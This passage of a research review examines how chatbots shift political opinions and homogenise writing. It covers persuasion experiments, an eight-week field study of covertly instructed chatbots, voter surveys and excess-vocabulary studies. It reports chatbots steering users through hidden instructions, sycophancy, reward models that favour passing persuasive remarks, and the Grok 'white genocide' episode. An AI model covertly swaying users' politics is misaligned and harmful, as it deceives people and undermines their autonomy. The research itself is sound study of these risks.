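A comparison between two releases of GPT-4o is closer to a test of ordinary training. The March 2025 release shifted opinions by 11.8 points and the August 2024 release by 8.6. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenAI's post-training, because they believe the two releases are the same size. If they are right, a company's routine updates can affect persuasiveness more than making a model ten times larger. OpenAI doesn't disclose enough about its training to show whether preference tuning was responsible. The researchers also told both releases to persuade, so the newer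 one may be better at arguing without being more likely to take sides by default.

### More claims and less accuracy

Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive. Across the eight strategies, each additional checkable claim was associated with a further shift of 0.30 points. Telling models to use facts and evidence worked better than any other strategy, including storytelling and moral appeals.

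However, the number of claims explains only a small part of the reward model's effect. Choosing replies with the reward model added an average of 1.15 claims to the Llama models' conversations. At 0.30 points per claim, this would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the actual gain of 2.32 points. The reward model must also have selected for other qualities, such as more relevant claims or better arguments.

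Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found that the persuasive advantage of using facts depends on the model. They ran two experiments with a total of 19,145 people, on the minimum wage and college tuition for illegal immigrants. The first experiment used the same instruction to rely on information as Hackenburg and colleagues. The instruction made no clear difference overall, but it reduced GPT-4.1's effect from 17 to 13 percentage points.

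Chen and colleagues also compared the models with campaign advertisements. On tuition for immigrants, a conversation raised the share of people in favour by 20 percentage points, and a video advertisement raised it by 14. These figures look larger than those of Hackenburg and colleagues partly because they count people in favour instead of measuring movement on a scale. A small shift on a scale can carry many people across the midpoint, as in the example at the start of this report.

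Making the chatbots more persuasive also made them somewhat less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had an AI model check 466,769 claims, and it rated 81% of them as accurate. Its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. Instructing the March 2025 release of GPT-4o to use facts raised the number of claims it made per conversation from fewer than 10 to more than 25, but lowered the accurate share from 78% to 62%. A participant would therefore have read nine or more inaccurate claims instead of about two. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered the Llama models' accuracy by 2.2 percentage points.

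The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. When the researchers told the largest Llama model to make up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive. Supervised training raised accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without a detectable change in persuasion. A developer could therefore penalise false claims without necessarily making the chatbot less persuasive. But a reward based only on opinion change does not reward accuracy, and people could end up with a new opinion and several false beliefs to support it.

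### Duration, demand effects and paid attention

Most of these experiments measured opinions immediately after a single session. Hackenburg and colleagues also contacted some participants a month after they had talked with GPT-4o for about nine minutes, and found that 36% to 42% of the original effect remained. That chatbot was set up to persuade, and the effect of a default lean may fade at a different rate.

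In Yale University's press release *AI's hidden bias* (2026), Karell calls the effects of the history summaries modest but says they could compound with frequent use. If 40% of each shift lasts a month and the shifts add up, the effect of monthly exposure would level off at about 1.7 times that of a single exposure. With the same assumptions and a constant rate of fading, the effect of daily exposure would level off at about 33 times. The daily figure is hard to believe, because people presumably stop responding to an argument they have heard many times. None of these experiments repeated the exposure, so they can't show how repeated exposures combine or where between these figures the cumulative effect lies.

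Participants may also have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. In the 2023 writing experiment, only about 14% of participants guessed that the researchers might be studying the assistant's influence on opinions. The later Cornell experiments mixed the relevant questions with unrelated ones to hide their purpose. Participants who read the history summaries saw only one version of each, so they had little reason to suspect a comparison.

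Demand effects are a greater concern when a chatbot openly argues for a position and participants answer the same questions before and after the conversation. They could have inflated the shifts that Hackenburg and colleagues found by comparing participants with people who had no persuasive conversation. They are less likely to explain the gain from the reward model, because everyone in that comparison talked to a chatbot that was trying to persuade them. The effect that remained a month later is also hard to attribute to demand effects.

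Dropouts are a smaller problem. Between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants left after being assigned to a condition, and the rate differed somewhat between conditions. Filling in the missing answers with participants' original opinions did not change the main results.

The experiments also paid people to take part. Participants in the persuasion experiments could stop after two turns and still receive their fee, yet they continued for seven on average, which suggests they were interested. But they had signed up for a study, and many people may never discuss politics with a chatbot unprompted. If one person in ten had a conversation that moved them by 9.4 points, the average in these experiments, the population's average would rise by 0.9 points at first. A month later, it would still be 0.3 to 0.4 points higher if the effect faded as GPT-4o's did. Measuring how often such conversations happen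 requires studies of everyday use.

Payment may have had a different effect in the writing experiments, where it gave people a reason to finish quickly. In the 2023 experiment, people who wrote for less than 160 seconds produced posts closer to the assistant's position than those who took four to six minutes. The slower writers' posts still shifted significantly, so haste can't explain the whole effect on what people wrote.

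### Changes in the spread of opinion

Hewitt and colleagues also measured the spread of opinion. After people discussed policy with a chatbot, the standard deviation of their opinions rose by about 0.1 points on the 0-to-10 scale, whereas it had fallen by 0.13 in the deliberative polls. The rise was not significantly larger than among people who talked about travel, so the experiment doesn't establish that chatbots widen disagreement.

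This is evidence against the strongest version of the homogenisation argument. If everyone had moved a fifth of the way towards one fixed position, the rate Burn-Murdoch assumed, a standard deviation of, say, 3 points would have fallen by 0.6. There was no fall close to that size after one conversation, although a smaller effect could still build up with repeated use.

The average gap between Democrats and Republicans didn't shrink either. It had narrowed by 0.31 points in the deliberative polls, but after people talked to a chatbot it changed by only 0.03 points, which was indistinguishable from zero. Hewitt and colleagues suggest sycophancy could be the reason, because a chatbot may challenge people less than someone with opposing views would. Their experiment didn't test this explanation, but it fits the finding that chatbots moved towards users more than users moved towards them.

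Deliberately slanted text can shift all political groups about equally or widen the gaps between them. The liberal history summaries moved liberals, moderates and conservatives by similar amounts (0.21, 0.18 and 0.19 points), leaving the gaps almost unchanged. The conservative summaries moved conservatives 0.17 points to the right but had no significant effect on liberals or moderates. On those estimates, giving everyone the same conservative summaries would widen the gap between conservatives and liberals.

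If every chatbot argued for the same side of an issue, opinions could become more alike, because people who disagreed with that side would move the most. In the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, people who initially disagreed with the chatbot's position moved by 15.2 points on average, compared with 9.4 points for all participants.

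## Field experiments and surveys of everyday chatbot use

Outside the laboratory, a chatbot's influence on political opinion also depends on how often users raise political topics. A 2026 field experiment measured this, and recent surveys show how many people use chatbots for news or political information.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested what a biased chatbot could achieve in ordinary use. They built a service resembling ChatGPT, with web search, voice and file uploads, and invited 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota to try it. About 4,400 enrolled, and 3,160 were active enough to enter the main experiment. Participants spent the first four weeks getting used to the service and were paid for tasks such as planning a trip. They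 could choose between two models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5.

The researchers then assigned them at random to three groups for eight weeks. In the covert group (1,422 people), the chatbot had a hidden instruction to argue against the user's own view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. The control group (1,106) used the ordinary chatbot. The remaining 632 also used it, but had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income during the final survey. Everyone earned $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations, on any subject.

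The chatbot's hidden instruction was to mention basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only if the user was already discussing something related, such as jobs or taxes. The researchers chose basic income because they expected few Americans to have firm views on it and because it comes up naturally in conversations about work and money.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One overt conversation |
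|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no item (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Rise in the feeling that the chatbot was trying to persuade (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |

The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero. It was statistically significant on the one-sided test the researchers had registered in advance, but the margin of error on the yes-or-no item runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points. Weak models can't explain why the effect was so small, because in an earlier test on paid online participants, a single conversation about basic income shifted opinions by 0.56 standard deviations with DeepSeek and 0.82 with Claude.

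### The exposure bottleneck

Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to encounter the topic of basic income, but after five weeks only a third had. The researchers then added an economics story to the service's daily news digest and suggested economic topics on its home page for all three groups. By the end, 60% of the covert group had seen the chatbot mention basic income at least once. The topic came up in about 3.4% of the group's conversations.

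The 0.034 is an intention-to-treat effect, so dividing it by the share of people exposed gives a rough effect per exposed person:

$$\frac{0.034}{0.60} \approx 0.057$$

This assumes that the hidden instruction had no effect on people who never saw the topic. That seems reasonable, although the instruction could in principle have affected other answers about the economy. In their own calculation, the researchers counted only people to whom the chatbot argued the assigned side, since some mentions were neutral. Among those who answered the final survey, being in the covert group raised the share of such people by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068.

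Limited exposure explains only part of the gap. Correcting for it doubles the covert effect, but the overt conversation still moved people about five times as much. One likely reason is that the covert conversations included much less text about basic income, with a median of 54 words per conversation compared with 212 in the overt chat.

Timing probably matters, because the researchers measured the overt effect within minutes, while a covert mention could be weeks old. The covert effect was 0.099 among people whose conversations had offered an opening for basic income in the 24 hours before the final survey, and 0.059 among those with an opening in the previous seven days. The effect seems to fade, though people who had used the chatbot so recently may have differed in other ways. If the overt effect faded as quickly as Hackenburg and colleagues found for GPT-4o, it would fall from 0.36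 to about 0.14 within a month. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey to measure any fading, but cancelled it because the covert effect was small.

The third of participants whose earlier chats had offered the most openings for persuasion averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 in the bottom third, but their views didn't shift any more. The effect also didn't grow over time in weekly surveys. This is weak evidence against the idea that the effects of repeated nudges build up, because the margin of error on the comparison allows for an increase as large as the whole average effect.

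### What users and reward models made of it

Although this effort was restrained, people in the covert group found the chatbot more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. Each difference was a little over a tenth of a standard deviation. However, they didn't send significantly fewer messages during the experiment, so the evidence of commercial harm comes from their stated intentions.

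In a further test relevant to preference tuning, the researchers took 437 user messages that did not mention basic income but drew a reply from the covert chatbot that did. They generated an openly persuasive reply to each message, then scored it and the covert reply with Skywork-Reward-V2, a public reward model. When both replies mentioned basic income, the covert one scored higher 80% of the time. When the openly persuasive reply did not mention it, the two scored about the same.

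If other reward models behave similarly, preference tuning would discourage a chatbot from lecturing people on a subject they hadn't raised, but would do little to discourage a passing remark about it.

### Pushing everyone in the same direction

During the familiarisation period, the researchers ran a side experiment that comes closer to testing a chatbot with one default stance. For about a week, one version of the chatbot argued that social media is good for mental health whenever the subject came up, while the other gave a balanced account. Participants were paid to discuss social media, so too little exposure was not a problem.

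Opinions differed by 0.168 standard deviations while the instructions were in effect and by 0.101, about 60% as much, three weeks later. After five to eight weeks the difference was between 0.06 and 0.08. By nine weeks it had fallen to 0.03, about a sixth of its original size, and was no longer statistically significant.

The initial effect is close to the 0.14 that Shu and colleagues found for GPT-4o's default history summaries. But this chatbot was much more slanted than chatbots ordinarily are, because it was instructed not to volunteer any harms.

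The effect came mainly from two of the five survey items. People who had talked to the favourable chatbot were less inclined to agree that heavy use harms young people or that scientists consider social media harmful. The difference on the item about scientists was still about 0.1 standard deviations after eight weeks. A chatbot may therefore change what people think experts believe for longer than it changes their overall view. However, the researchers did not preregister this experiment, and with five items measured seven times, some of the pattern could be chance.

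### What the field experiment leaves out

All three groups in the main experiment used preference-tuned models. If that tuning made DeepSeek and Claude favor one side on basic income or sound too sure, it also did so in the control group, so comparing the groups can't reveal that effect. The experiment measures only the effect of adding an instruction to a tuned chatbot.

The chatbot also argued against each user's view, so it pushed people in opposite directions. Opponents of basic income moved 0.057 standard deviations towards it, and supporters moved 0.022 away from it. Since supporters outnumbered opponents by almost two to one, the group's average view changed by less than 0.01 standard deviations. A chatbot with one default stance would push both sides in the same direction and would agree with many of its users.

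The bottleneck also doesn't apply equally to everything that tuning might change. An argument about basic income can reach users only when the subject comes up, but a habit of confident wording can affect almost any answer, from tax advice to a recipe. Velez and colleagues didn't measure how sure people were of their opinions, so we can't tell from their results whether confident wording affects that.

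Other limits could make the estimated effects too high or too low. The experiment covered one issue, on which the researchers thought opinions would be easy to change, and they expect smaller effects on more polarised issues. Effects might be larger if a company trained a chatbot to persuade instead of only instructing it to. Only about one in 1,100 people invited enrolled, and participants were more Democratic and more likely to vote than registered voters as a whole. They also knew that they might encounter persuasive content.

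### Chatbots and web search in the 2024 British election

A chatbot that shifts opinions slightly may still leave people better informed, depending on what they would have used otherwise. At the UK AI Security Institute, Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues compared chatbots with ordinary searching in *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025). They also surveyed 2,499 British adults in the four days after the July 2024 general election.

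Of those who used chatbots, 32% had used them to research politics or current affairs before the election, equivalent to 13% of eligible voters. When asked in the survey about their sources of political information over the previous four weeks, 9% named chatbots, 54% television and 36% social media. The 9% figure may better reflect how many people relied on chatbots, since someone could look up a single policy without thinking of the chatbot as a source.

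Most people who had used chatbots for political information considered them accurate (87%) and politically neutral (62%). They were about evenly divided on whether the chatbot had influenced their perspective. Of those who thought it had, 63% said the influence was liberal. But people may not notice when a chatbot influences them, as in the writing experiments.

In the first trial, 1,147 people rated true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and COVID-19. They then researched two of these subjects with either a chatbot (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 or Mistral) or a search engine, and rated the claims again. Research improved people's ability to tell true claims from false ones by 0.26 on the study's statistical scale. The estimated difference between chatbots and search was only 0.02, with a margin from −0.09 to 0.13. Because that margin includes a chatbot advantage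 half as large as the whole gain from research, the trial establishes only that the tools were roughly equal.

Doing research moved people's political opinions towards progressive positions by 0.23 on the same scale, about equally with chatbots and with search. The shift could come from the facts people found, or from a slant that the web and the models share. If Luettgau and colleagues had tested only chatbots, it would have looked like the effect of a left-leaning model.

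In a second trial, with 1,711 people, the researchers instructed GPT-4o to be persuasive or sycophantic. Neither instruction affected how well people told true claims from false ones. This result doesn't necessarily contradict the large effects in other persuasion experiments, because the persuasive chatbot took a randomly chosen side. The reported estimate compares true claims with false ones and doesn't track movement towards the chatbot's side, so shifts towards and away from a true claim would cancel out. The trial is therefore evidence that such chatbots didn't leave people worse informed on average, but weak evidence about whether they persuaded anyone.

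The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections may be somewhat exaggerated, but warns that models change with each release. Search has also changed. Eddy (2026) reports in *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* that 77% of US adults now come across these summaries at least sometimes, so a trial comparing chatbots with search today would partly compare one language model with another.

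### How many people ask chatbots about politics

The best American figures come from the Pew Research Center, which surveyed adults several times in 2026. Its reports include Haner's *The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (2026) and Van Green's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), which covers the weeks before the midterm elections. The figure for overall use comes from another Pew survey, as reported in TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026).

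| What people do | Share of US adults |
|---|---|
| See AI summaries in search results at least sometimes | 77% |
| Use chatbots for any purpose | 49% |
| Get news from chatbots at least sometimes | 15% |
| Use chatbots for information about the midterms | 8% |
| Get news from chatbots often | 3% |
| Prefer chatbots to other sources of news | 1% |

In a country of about 270 million adults, some 40 million get news from chatbots at least sometimes, and a little over 20 million used them for information about the midterms. The share who get news from chatbots at least sometimes has risen from 9% in 2025, and the share who never do has fallen from 75% to 65%. Haner also reports that 57% of those who ever get news from chatbots come across inaccurate information at least sometimes, which suggests that many of them read the answers with some suspicion.

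If a default lean moved each of the 15% by 0.14 standard deviations, the estimate from the history summaries, the average opinion of all adults would move by about 0.02 standard deviations. By the earlier sample-size calculation, a trial would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect a difference that small, so ordinary opinion polls would not detect it. The real shift could well be smaller, because not all news has a political slant and the effect would fade.

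Conversation records show a similar pattern. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of 250,000 American conversations with Claude from late September 2026. About 0.5% concerned elections or voting, and in 0.01% the user asked whom or what to vote for. Politics, public policy and social issues together made up 5.75%. People in the field experiment had about 64 conversations each over the eight weeks, so at the 5.75% rate each person would have had three or four political conversations.

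Users could differ widely from these averages. A commenter on the newsletter Free Systems points out that one person may start many conversations on the same topic. If users average 64 conversations and 0.5% of those are about elections, about a third of users might have had one such conversation each, or 3% might have had ten. A shared lean would reach far more people in the first case, but each would be exposed to it much less.

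Most political conversations with chatbots are also practical. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that information seeking, writing and work with documents made up 89.5% of users' political messages in the records it studied. The subjects included taxes, courts and state services as well as parties. Free Systems' *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* likewise found that people ask for information instead of recommendations, and do so more often near elections. A chatbot has little chance to express an opinion when it helps someone with a tax form, but the history summaries suggest that it can still influence people who ask only for information.

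### Trials that give some people a chatbot and others none

The most direct way to measure the total effect of chatbots would be to give them to some people and withhold them from others. Taylor and Richey did this on a small scale in *AI chatbots and political learning*. In two nationally representative American experiments, on crime rates and vaccine safety, people used ChatGPT, Google Search or nothing. Those who used ChatGPT learned more than those without help and were confident in what they had learned. Google users had much the same results, but ChatGPT users understood the material better.

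In another trial, Ash, Galletta and Opocher assigned Californian voters to use either a digital version of the official guide to the state's November 2024 ballot measures or BallotBot, a chatbot that drew on the guide. The chatbot helped people answer detailed questions and made them less overconfident. This runs against the worry that chatbots make people overconfident, but BallotBot worked from an official source, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers from whatever it has learned or can find online. A commenter on Free Systems considers the trial far too small to detect or rule out an interesting effect on people's opinions.

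Both trials measured what people learned from a particular task, not how months of chatbot access affect opinions compared with going without. Researchers could test this by paying regular users to give up chatbots for a while, but the trial would have to be very large. Some people would keep using chatbots, and if only a fraction $c$ complied, the measured effect would shrink to $c$ times its full size and the required sample would grow by a factor of $1/c^2$. Detecting an effect of 0.05 standard deviations would require about 6,300 people per group with full compliance and 17,500 with 60% compliance.

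Even then, the result would combine the effects of preference tuning, training text and whatever people used instead of the chatbot. To isolate the effect of preference tuning, a company would have to randomly assign users to versions of the same model that differed only in that stage of training.

### Whether laboratory results overstate real influence

Velez and colleagues think experiments that pay people to talk with a chatbot exaggerate the danger, because they measure how persuasive the chatbot is once a persuasive conversation has begun. In ordinary use such conversations are rare, and the people who start them tend to be the most politically engaged, whose views are hardest to change. Persuasion researchers have long faced this gap between experiments and everyday life, and the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to explain it in 1959.

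Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, similarly argues in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* that getting someone's attention is harder than persuading them. Simon cites an estimate that, including the price of reaching people, a campaign using language models would spend $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 by traditional methods. That saving is modest for a technology that produces arguments at almost no cost. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026) adds that most people will probably keep consuming little political news however widely they use AI, which makes lasting change in public opinion difficult.

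These arguments apply best to a campaigner who has to find an audience. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has one, and it can influence what people talk about. In the field experiment, a news story and some suggested topics nearly doubled exposure in three weeks, even though no one had to discuss the economy. AI summaries in search results require even less of users, because they appear without anyone asking for a chatbot's view. None of the experiments covered here measured whether those summaries change opinions.

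A different reply is that small effects on many topics may add up. It is partly right. Suppose a chatbot moves people by $d$ standard deviations in the same political direction on each of $k$ issues, and people's views on any two issues have a correlation of $\rho$. Their overall position, averaged over the issues, then moves by

$$d\,\sqrt{\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}}$$

standard deviations. With the covert effect of 0.034, twenty issues and a correlation of 0.2, the overall shift is about 0.07. That is twice the effect on one issue, not twenty times, and however many issues are added it can't exceed 0.076. The calculation also assumes that users encounter the lean on every issue as often as the covert group encountered basic income. On the researchers' service, abortion came up in only 0.04% of conversations and immigration in 0.3%.

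Velez and colleagues acknowledge that an effect as small as theirs could still decide a close election. Whether effects build up over time is less certain, given the fading in the social media experiment and the lack of growth over eight weeks. The calculations also leave out any influence that users pass on to people who don't use chatbots.

Velez and colleagues expect that a company trying to shift its users' politics on many issues at once would be easier to catch, because auditors could see its chatbot's answers change. The press soon reported one blatant case in May 2025, when Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about subjects such as baseball. But an audit that looks for sudden changes would miss a political lean that a model acquired from preference tuning before its release.

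## Signs of convergence in what people write and say

Chatbots have left clear traces in what people write and fainter ones in how they speak. Researchers can look for these traces in millions of existing texts and recordings, without recruiting anyone or waiting for a political topic to come up. People's wording has become more alike, and some evidence connects this to preference tuning. Opinions are much harder to study this way, because people can use the same words for different views and can send text they didn't write.

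### Counting excess words

Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025), in *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, borrowed their method from research on excess deaths in the COVID-19 pandemic. Using 15.1 million biomedical abstracts, they projected how often each word would appear in 2024 from its trend in 2021 and 2022, then compared that projection with how often it actually appeared. "Delves" appeared in 28 times as many abstracts as expected. The share of abstracts containing "potential", a much more common word, was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected.

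New words enter scientific writing every year, usually because the subject matter changes. The researchers found 190 excess words in abstracts from 2021, nearly all related to the pandemic, and 454 in abstracts from 2024, nearly all related to style. From these style words, they calculated that language models had processed at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts.

That was a cautious minimum. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak (2026), in *Most biomedical publications show signs of LLM-assisted writing*, tightened the calculation and applied it to 1.2 million full papers. Let $s$ be the share of texts written with a model's help. If a word appears in a share $p_{\text{human}}$ of unassisted texts and $p_{\text{LLM}}$ of assisted ones, its overall frequency is

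$$q = (1-s)\,p_{\text{human}} + s\,p_{\text{LLM}}, \quad\text{so}\quad s = \frac{q - p_{\text{human}}}{p_{\text{LLM}} - p_{\text{human}}}$$

In December 2025, 50% of abstracts contained the word "these", whereas the trend from 2018 to 2022 pointed to 33%. Nobody knows how many of the assisted abstracts contained it. If all of them did, $s$, the share of abstracts that were assisted, would be 0.17/0.67, or 25%, which is its smallest possible value. If only 70% did, $s$ would be 46%.

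Counting a single word gives a loose minimum for the share of assisted texts, because many of them don't contain that word. Holzwarth and colleagues therefore counted texts with at least one word from a larger set, and chose the set that gave the highest minimum. Nearly every assisted text should contain at least one of these words, which brings the minimum close to the true share.

| Estimated share with a model's help | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | December 2025 |
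|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstracts | 9% | 31% | 53% | 68% |
| Full papers | 19% | 52% | 77% | 89% |

The 89% includes papers in which a model only polished a few paragraphs. In passages of equal length, the December figure was 68% for discussion sections, where authors interpret their results, and 32% for methods sections.

The estimates depend on a trend line that ends in 2022 and has to hold for three more years. In a simulation, the method recovered the true share to within 2 percentage points, but the researchers had supplied the correct human word frequencies, so this didn't test the trend line. The method also counts authors as assisted if they pick up words typical of chatbots and type them unaided, and it may miss assisted authors who delete those words. The estimates still roughly agree with a publisher's survey from mid-2025, in which over 70% of respondents said they used language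 models to help with writing.

The same data show convergence between groups of authors. In 2022, 92% of papers from mainly English-speaking countries contained at least one of a fixed set of marker words, compared with 79% from elsewhere. By 2025 the figures were 96% and 95%. The measure probably exaggerates the convergence, since two groups near 100% can't differ by much.

### From raters' choices to favourite words

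The magnification described earlier could make chatbots overuse certain words even if raters hardly cared about them. Slocum and colleagues give the example of two synonyms that people use about equally often. After tuning, a chatbot could use one of them almost every time.

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, looked for such a preference. They first had two versions of Llama 3.2, a base model and a tuned one, complete 9,853 abstracts from 2020 after seeing the first half of each. The tuned model used "underscore" 125 times per million words, compared with 4 times for the base model. Of 32 words that other researchers had identified as typical of chatbots, 28 were more common in the tuned model's text. The tuned model had also gone through instruction tuning and safety training, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of preferences.

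The researchers then imitated the rating process. Tuned Llama wrote many versions of the same abstracts, and the researchers picked 30 pairs of similar length in which one version had many of the favoured words and the other had few. Because AI companies often hire raters in the Global South, the researchers recruited 400 people there, 90% from Africa and 10% from Southeast Asia. After removing inattentive participants, they had 4,039 ratings. Participants chose the version with more of the favoured words 52.4% of the time.

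Juzek and Ward call this preference highly significant, but their test treats every rating as independent, even though each person rated up to 20 pairs. Their second analysis, which allows for differences between people and between pairs, gives the same 52.4% with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points, so the raters may have had no preference. The significance level they report for that analysis comes from comparing the figure with zero instead of 50%.

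Even if the preference is real, its effect depends heavily on the KL penalty. By the earlier formula, a 52.4% preference gives odds of 2.6 to 1 in favour of the wordier version at $\beta = 0.1$, and about 15,000 to 1 at $\beta = 0.01$. The word "nuanced" also goes against the theory. It had the largest proportional increase, from 0.6 to 51 uses per million words, yet versions containing it won only 46.6% of the time. Perhaps participants had learned to recognise it as a chatbot word, while the raters who shaped Llama might not have.

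Preference tuning is thus a plausible cause of the overused words, but this experiment doesn't establish it. The evidence for other habits has a similar gap. *Artificial Epanorthosis* (2026) examines chatbots' tendency to correct a statement for emphasis, as in "not a setback but an opportunity". It describes human feedback as probably the decisive cause, but acknowledges that this is an inference, because it compares tuned models with people and not with base models.

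### Chatbot words in unscripted speech

Word counts can't show whether a scientist pasted in "delve" from a chatbot or has started to use the word. Speech can help settle this if the speaker isn't reading aloud. *The Impact of Large Language Models in Academia* (Geng, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that words such as "significant" had become more common in talks at machine learning conferences, but speakers often prepare such talks in writing.

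In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) tried to exclude scripted speech. The revised version of their study starts with 1.4 million podcast episodes published between 2017 and April 2026. They kept only episodes in which at least two speakers took turns during a ten-minute sample. They also trained a classifier on human judgements of how spontaneous a recording sounded, based on signs such as filler words, hesitations and self-corrections. These filters left 824,634 episodes.

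For each word that ChatGPT favours, the researchers built a comparison from words that it neither favours nor avoids and whose use had followed a similar trend before ChatGPT's release. The table shows how far the use of "delve" departed from its comparison.

| Type of podcast | 13 to 18 months after release | Last six months of data |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | +44% | −15% |
| Education | +32% | −11% |
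| Business | +31% | −30% |
| All categories | +9% | −35% |

The rise was clearest in science and technology, where the margin ran from 22% to 63%. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so. When the researchers repeated the analysis as if ChatGPT had come out in earlier months, they found no such rise, which counts against the explanation that a trend was already under way.

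The later fall in the use of "delve" coincided with publicity about it as a sign of machine writing and with the arrival of newer models. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" remained more frequent than their comparisons. People can evidently drop a chatbot's word once they know where it came from, but warning people about a biased writing assistant did not stop it from shifting their opinions.

The filter may have missed some scripted episodes, since the classifier was about 90% accurate. If a tenth of the remaining episodes were scripted, a 5.4-fold rise of "delve" in those alone would produce the 44% increase. A rise that large is plausible, given the 28-fold rise of "delves" in abstracts.

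A preregistered experiment gives better evidence that people adopt a chatbot's words. Yakura and colleagues had 496 people play a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that consistently used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated tasks, participants described new pictures aloud with no chatbot present. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23%. Only 15 people had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

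People pick up words from one another about as much as they do from chatbots, so the experiment doesn't show that chatbots have a special influence on word choice. Saying "mug" instead of "cup" also doesn't imply any particular belief. A test more relevant to public opinion would use pairs such as "estate tax" and "death tax", and check whether people who adopted the chatbot's term also changed their view of the tax.

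A smaller study found a similar rise but did not establish the cause. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared equal numbers of episodes from before and after 2022 for each of 17 conversational podcasts, 22.1 million words in all. Twenty words associated with AI became about 23% more common overall, while their synonyms barely changed. The changes varied a lot from word to word, and "crucial" and "realm" became significantly rarer. "Align" became 37% more common, but that may partly reflect more discussion of AI alignment on science and technology podcasts.

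### Essays and stories written with a model

The word counts come from everyday writing, where people choose whether to use a chatbot. Experiments can assign the tool at random. *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) describes an early experiment that also compared a base model with a tuned one. In it, 38 experienced writers produced 300 short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students should learn at school. In each session, a writer worked once alone, once with the base version of GPT-3 and once with InstructGPT, the tuned model. The models offered five continuations whenever the writer asked.

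| Measure | Alone | With GPT-3 (base) | With InstructGPT (tuned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of text from the model | – | 36% | 32% |
| Similarity of main points between essays (0–1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |

Writers accepted about 70% of the suggestions from either model, but only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike. The researchers had recorded every keystroke, so they could separate the writers' own text from the model's, and they found that the extra similarity came from the text InstructGPT supplied. The writers' own points were no more alike with InstructGPT than with GPT-3, and their own phrasing was about as varied as when they worked alone.

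This is the most direct evidence here that tuning can narrow what a group of people writes, but the narrowing was small, and the experiment involved few writers and old models. InstructGPT had also been trained on example answers, and the same kind of training removed much of the variety in one of the newer models described earlier.

In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), 293 people wrote eight-sentence stories, some with access to one or up to five story ideas from GPT-4. Another 600 people rated stories by writers with access to up to five ideas 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness (suitability for publication) than unaided stories. The least creative writers gained the most. But stories by writers with access to GPT-4 resembled one another more. With one idea, the increase in similarity was about 11%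 of the range among unaided stories. Each writer therefore had a reason to use GPT-4, even though its use made the group's stories less varied.

Later studies mostly find the same narrowing. *Generative AI and Creativity* (2025), a meta-analysis, estimates that variety falls by 0.86 standard deviations when people work with AI, but it draws on only six results with 1,017 participants. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) cites a replication by Anderson, Shah and Kreminski in which ideas produced with ChatGPT clustered together. In *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026), ideas generated by GPT-3 and GPT-4 were less varied than people's in all five datasets, though the difference ranged from small to very large.

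These follow-ups compare people or ideas with and without AI, so they support Doshi and Hauser's result more than they support the contrast between base and tuned models. The narrowing also seems to depend on how people use AI. In a preregistered experiment on writing metaphors, *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) found that the loss of variety was concentrated where AI supplied the ideas. When people used AI but came up with the ideas themselves, groups with more varied language backgrounds still produced more varied metaphors.

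### From shared wording to shared opinion

*The homogenizing effect of large language models on human expression and thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2026) argues that language, perspective and reasoning are all converging. In this account, models favour patterns common in their training text, and RLHF strengthens this tendency. People then absorb the output, and some of what they write becomes training text for later models. Sourati and colleagues worry that the views of wealthy, educated Westerners will come to look like a consensus, and that step-by-step explanations will displace more intuitive ways of solving problems.

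They also acknowledge that some standardisation is useful because it makes coordination easier and can protect people from prejudice against their dialect. It can also protect privacy, because a polished text reveals less about its author. The same polishing could hide early signs of Alzheimer's disease, such as missing function words and repetition.

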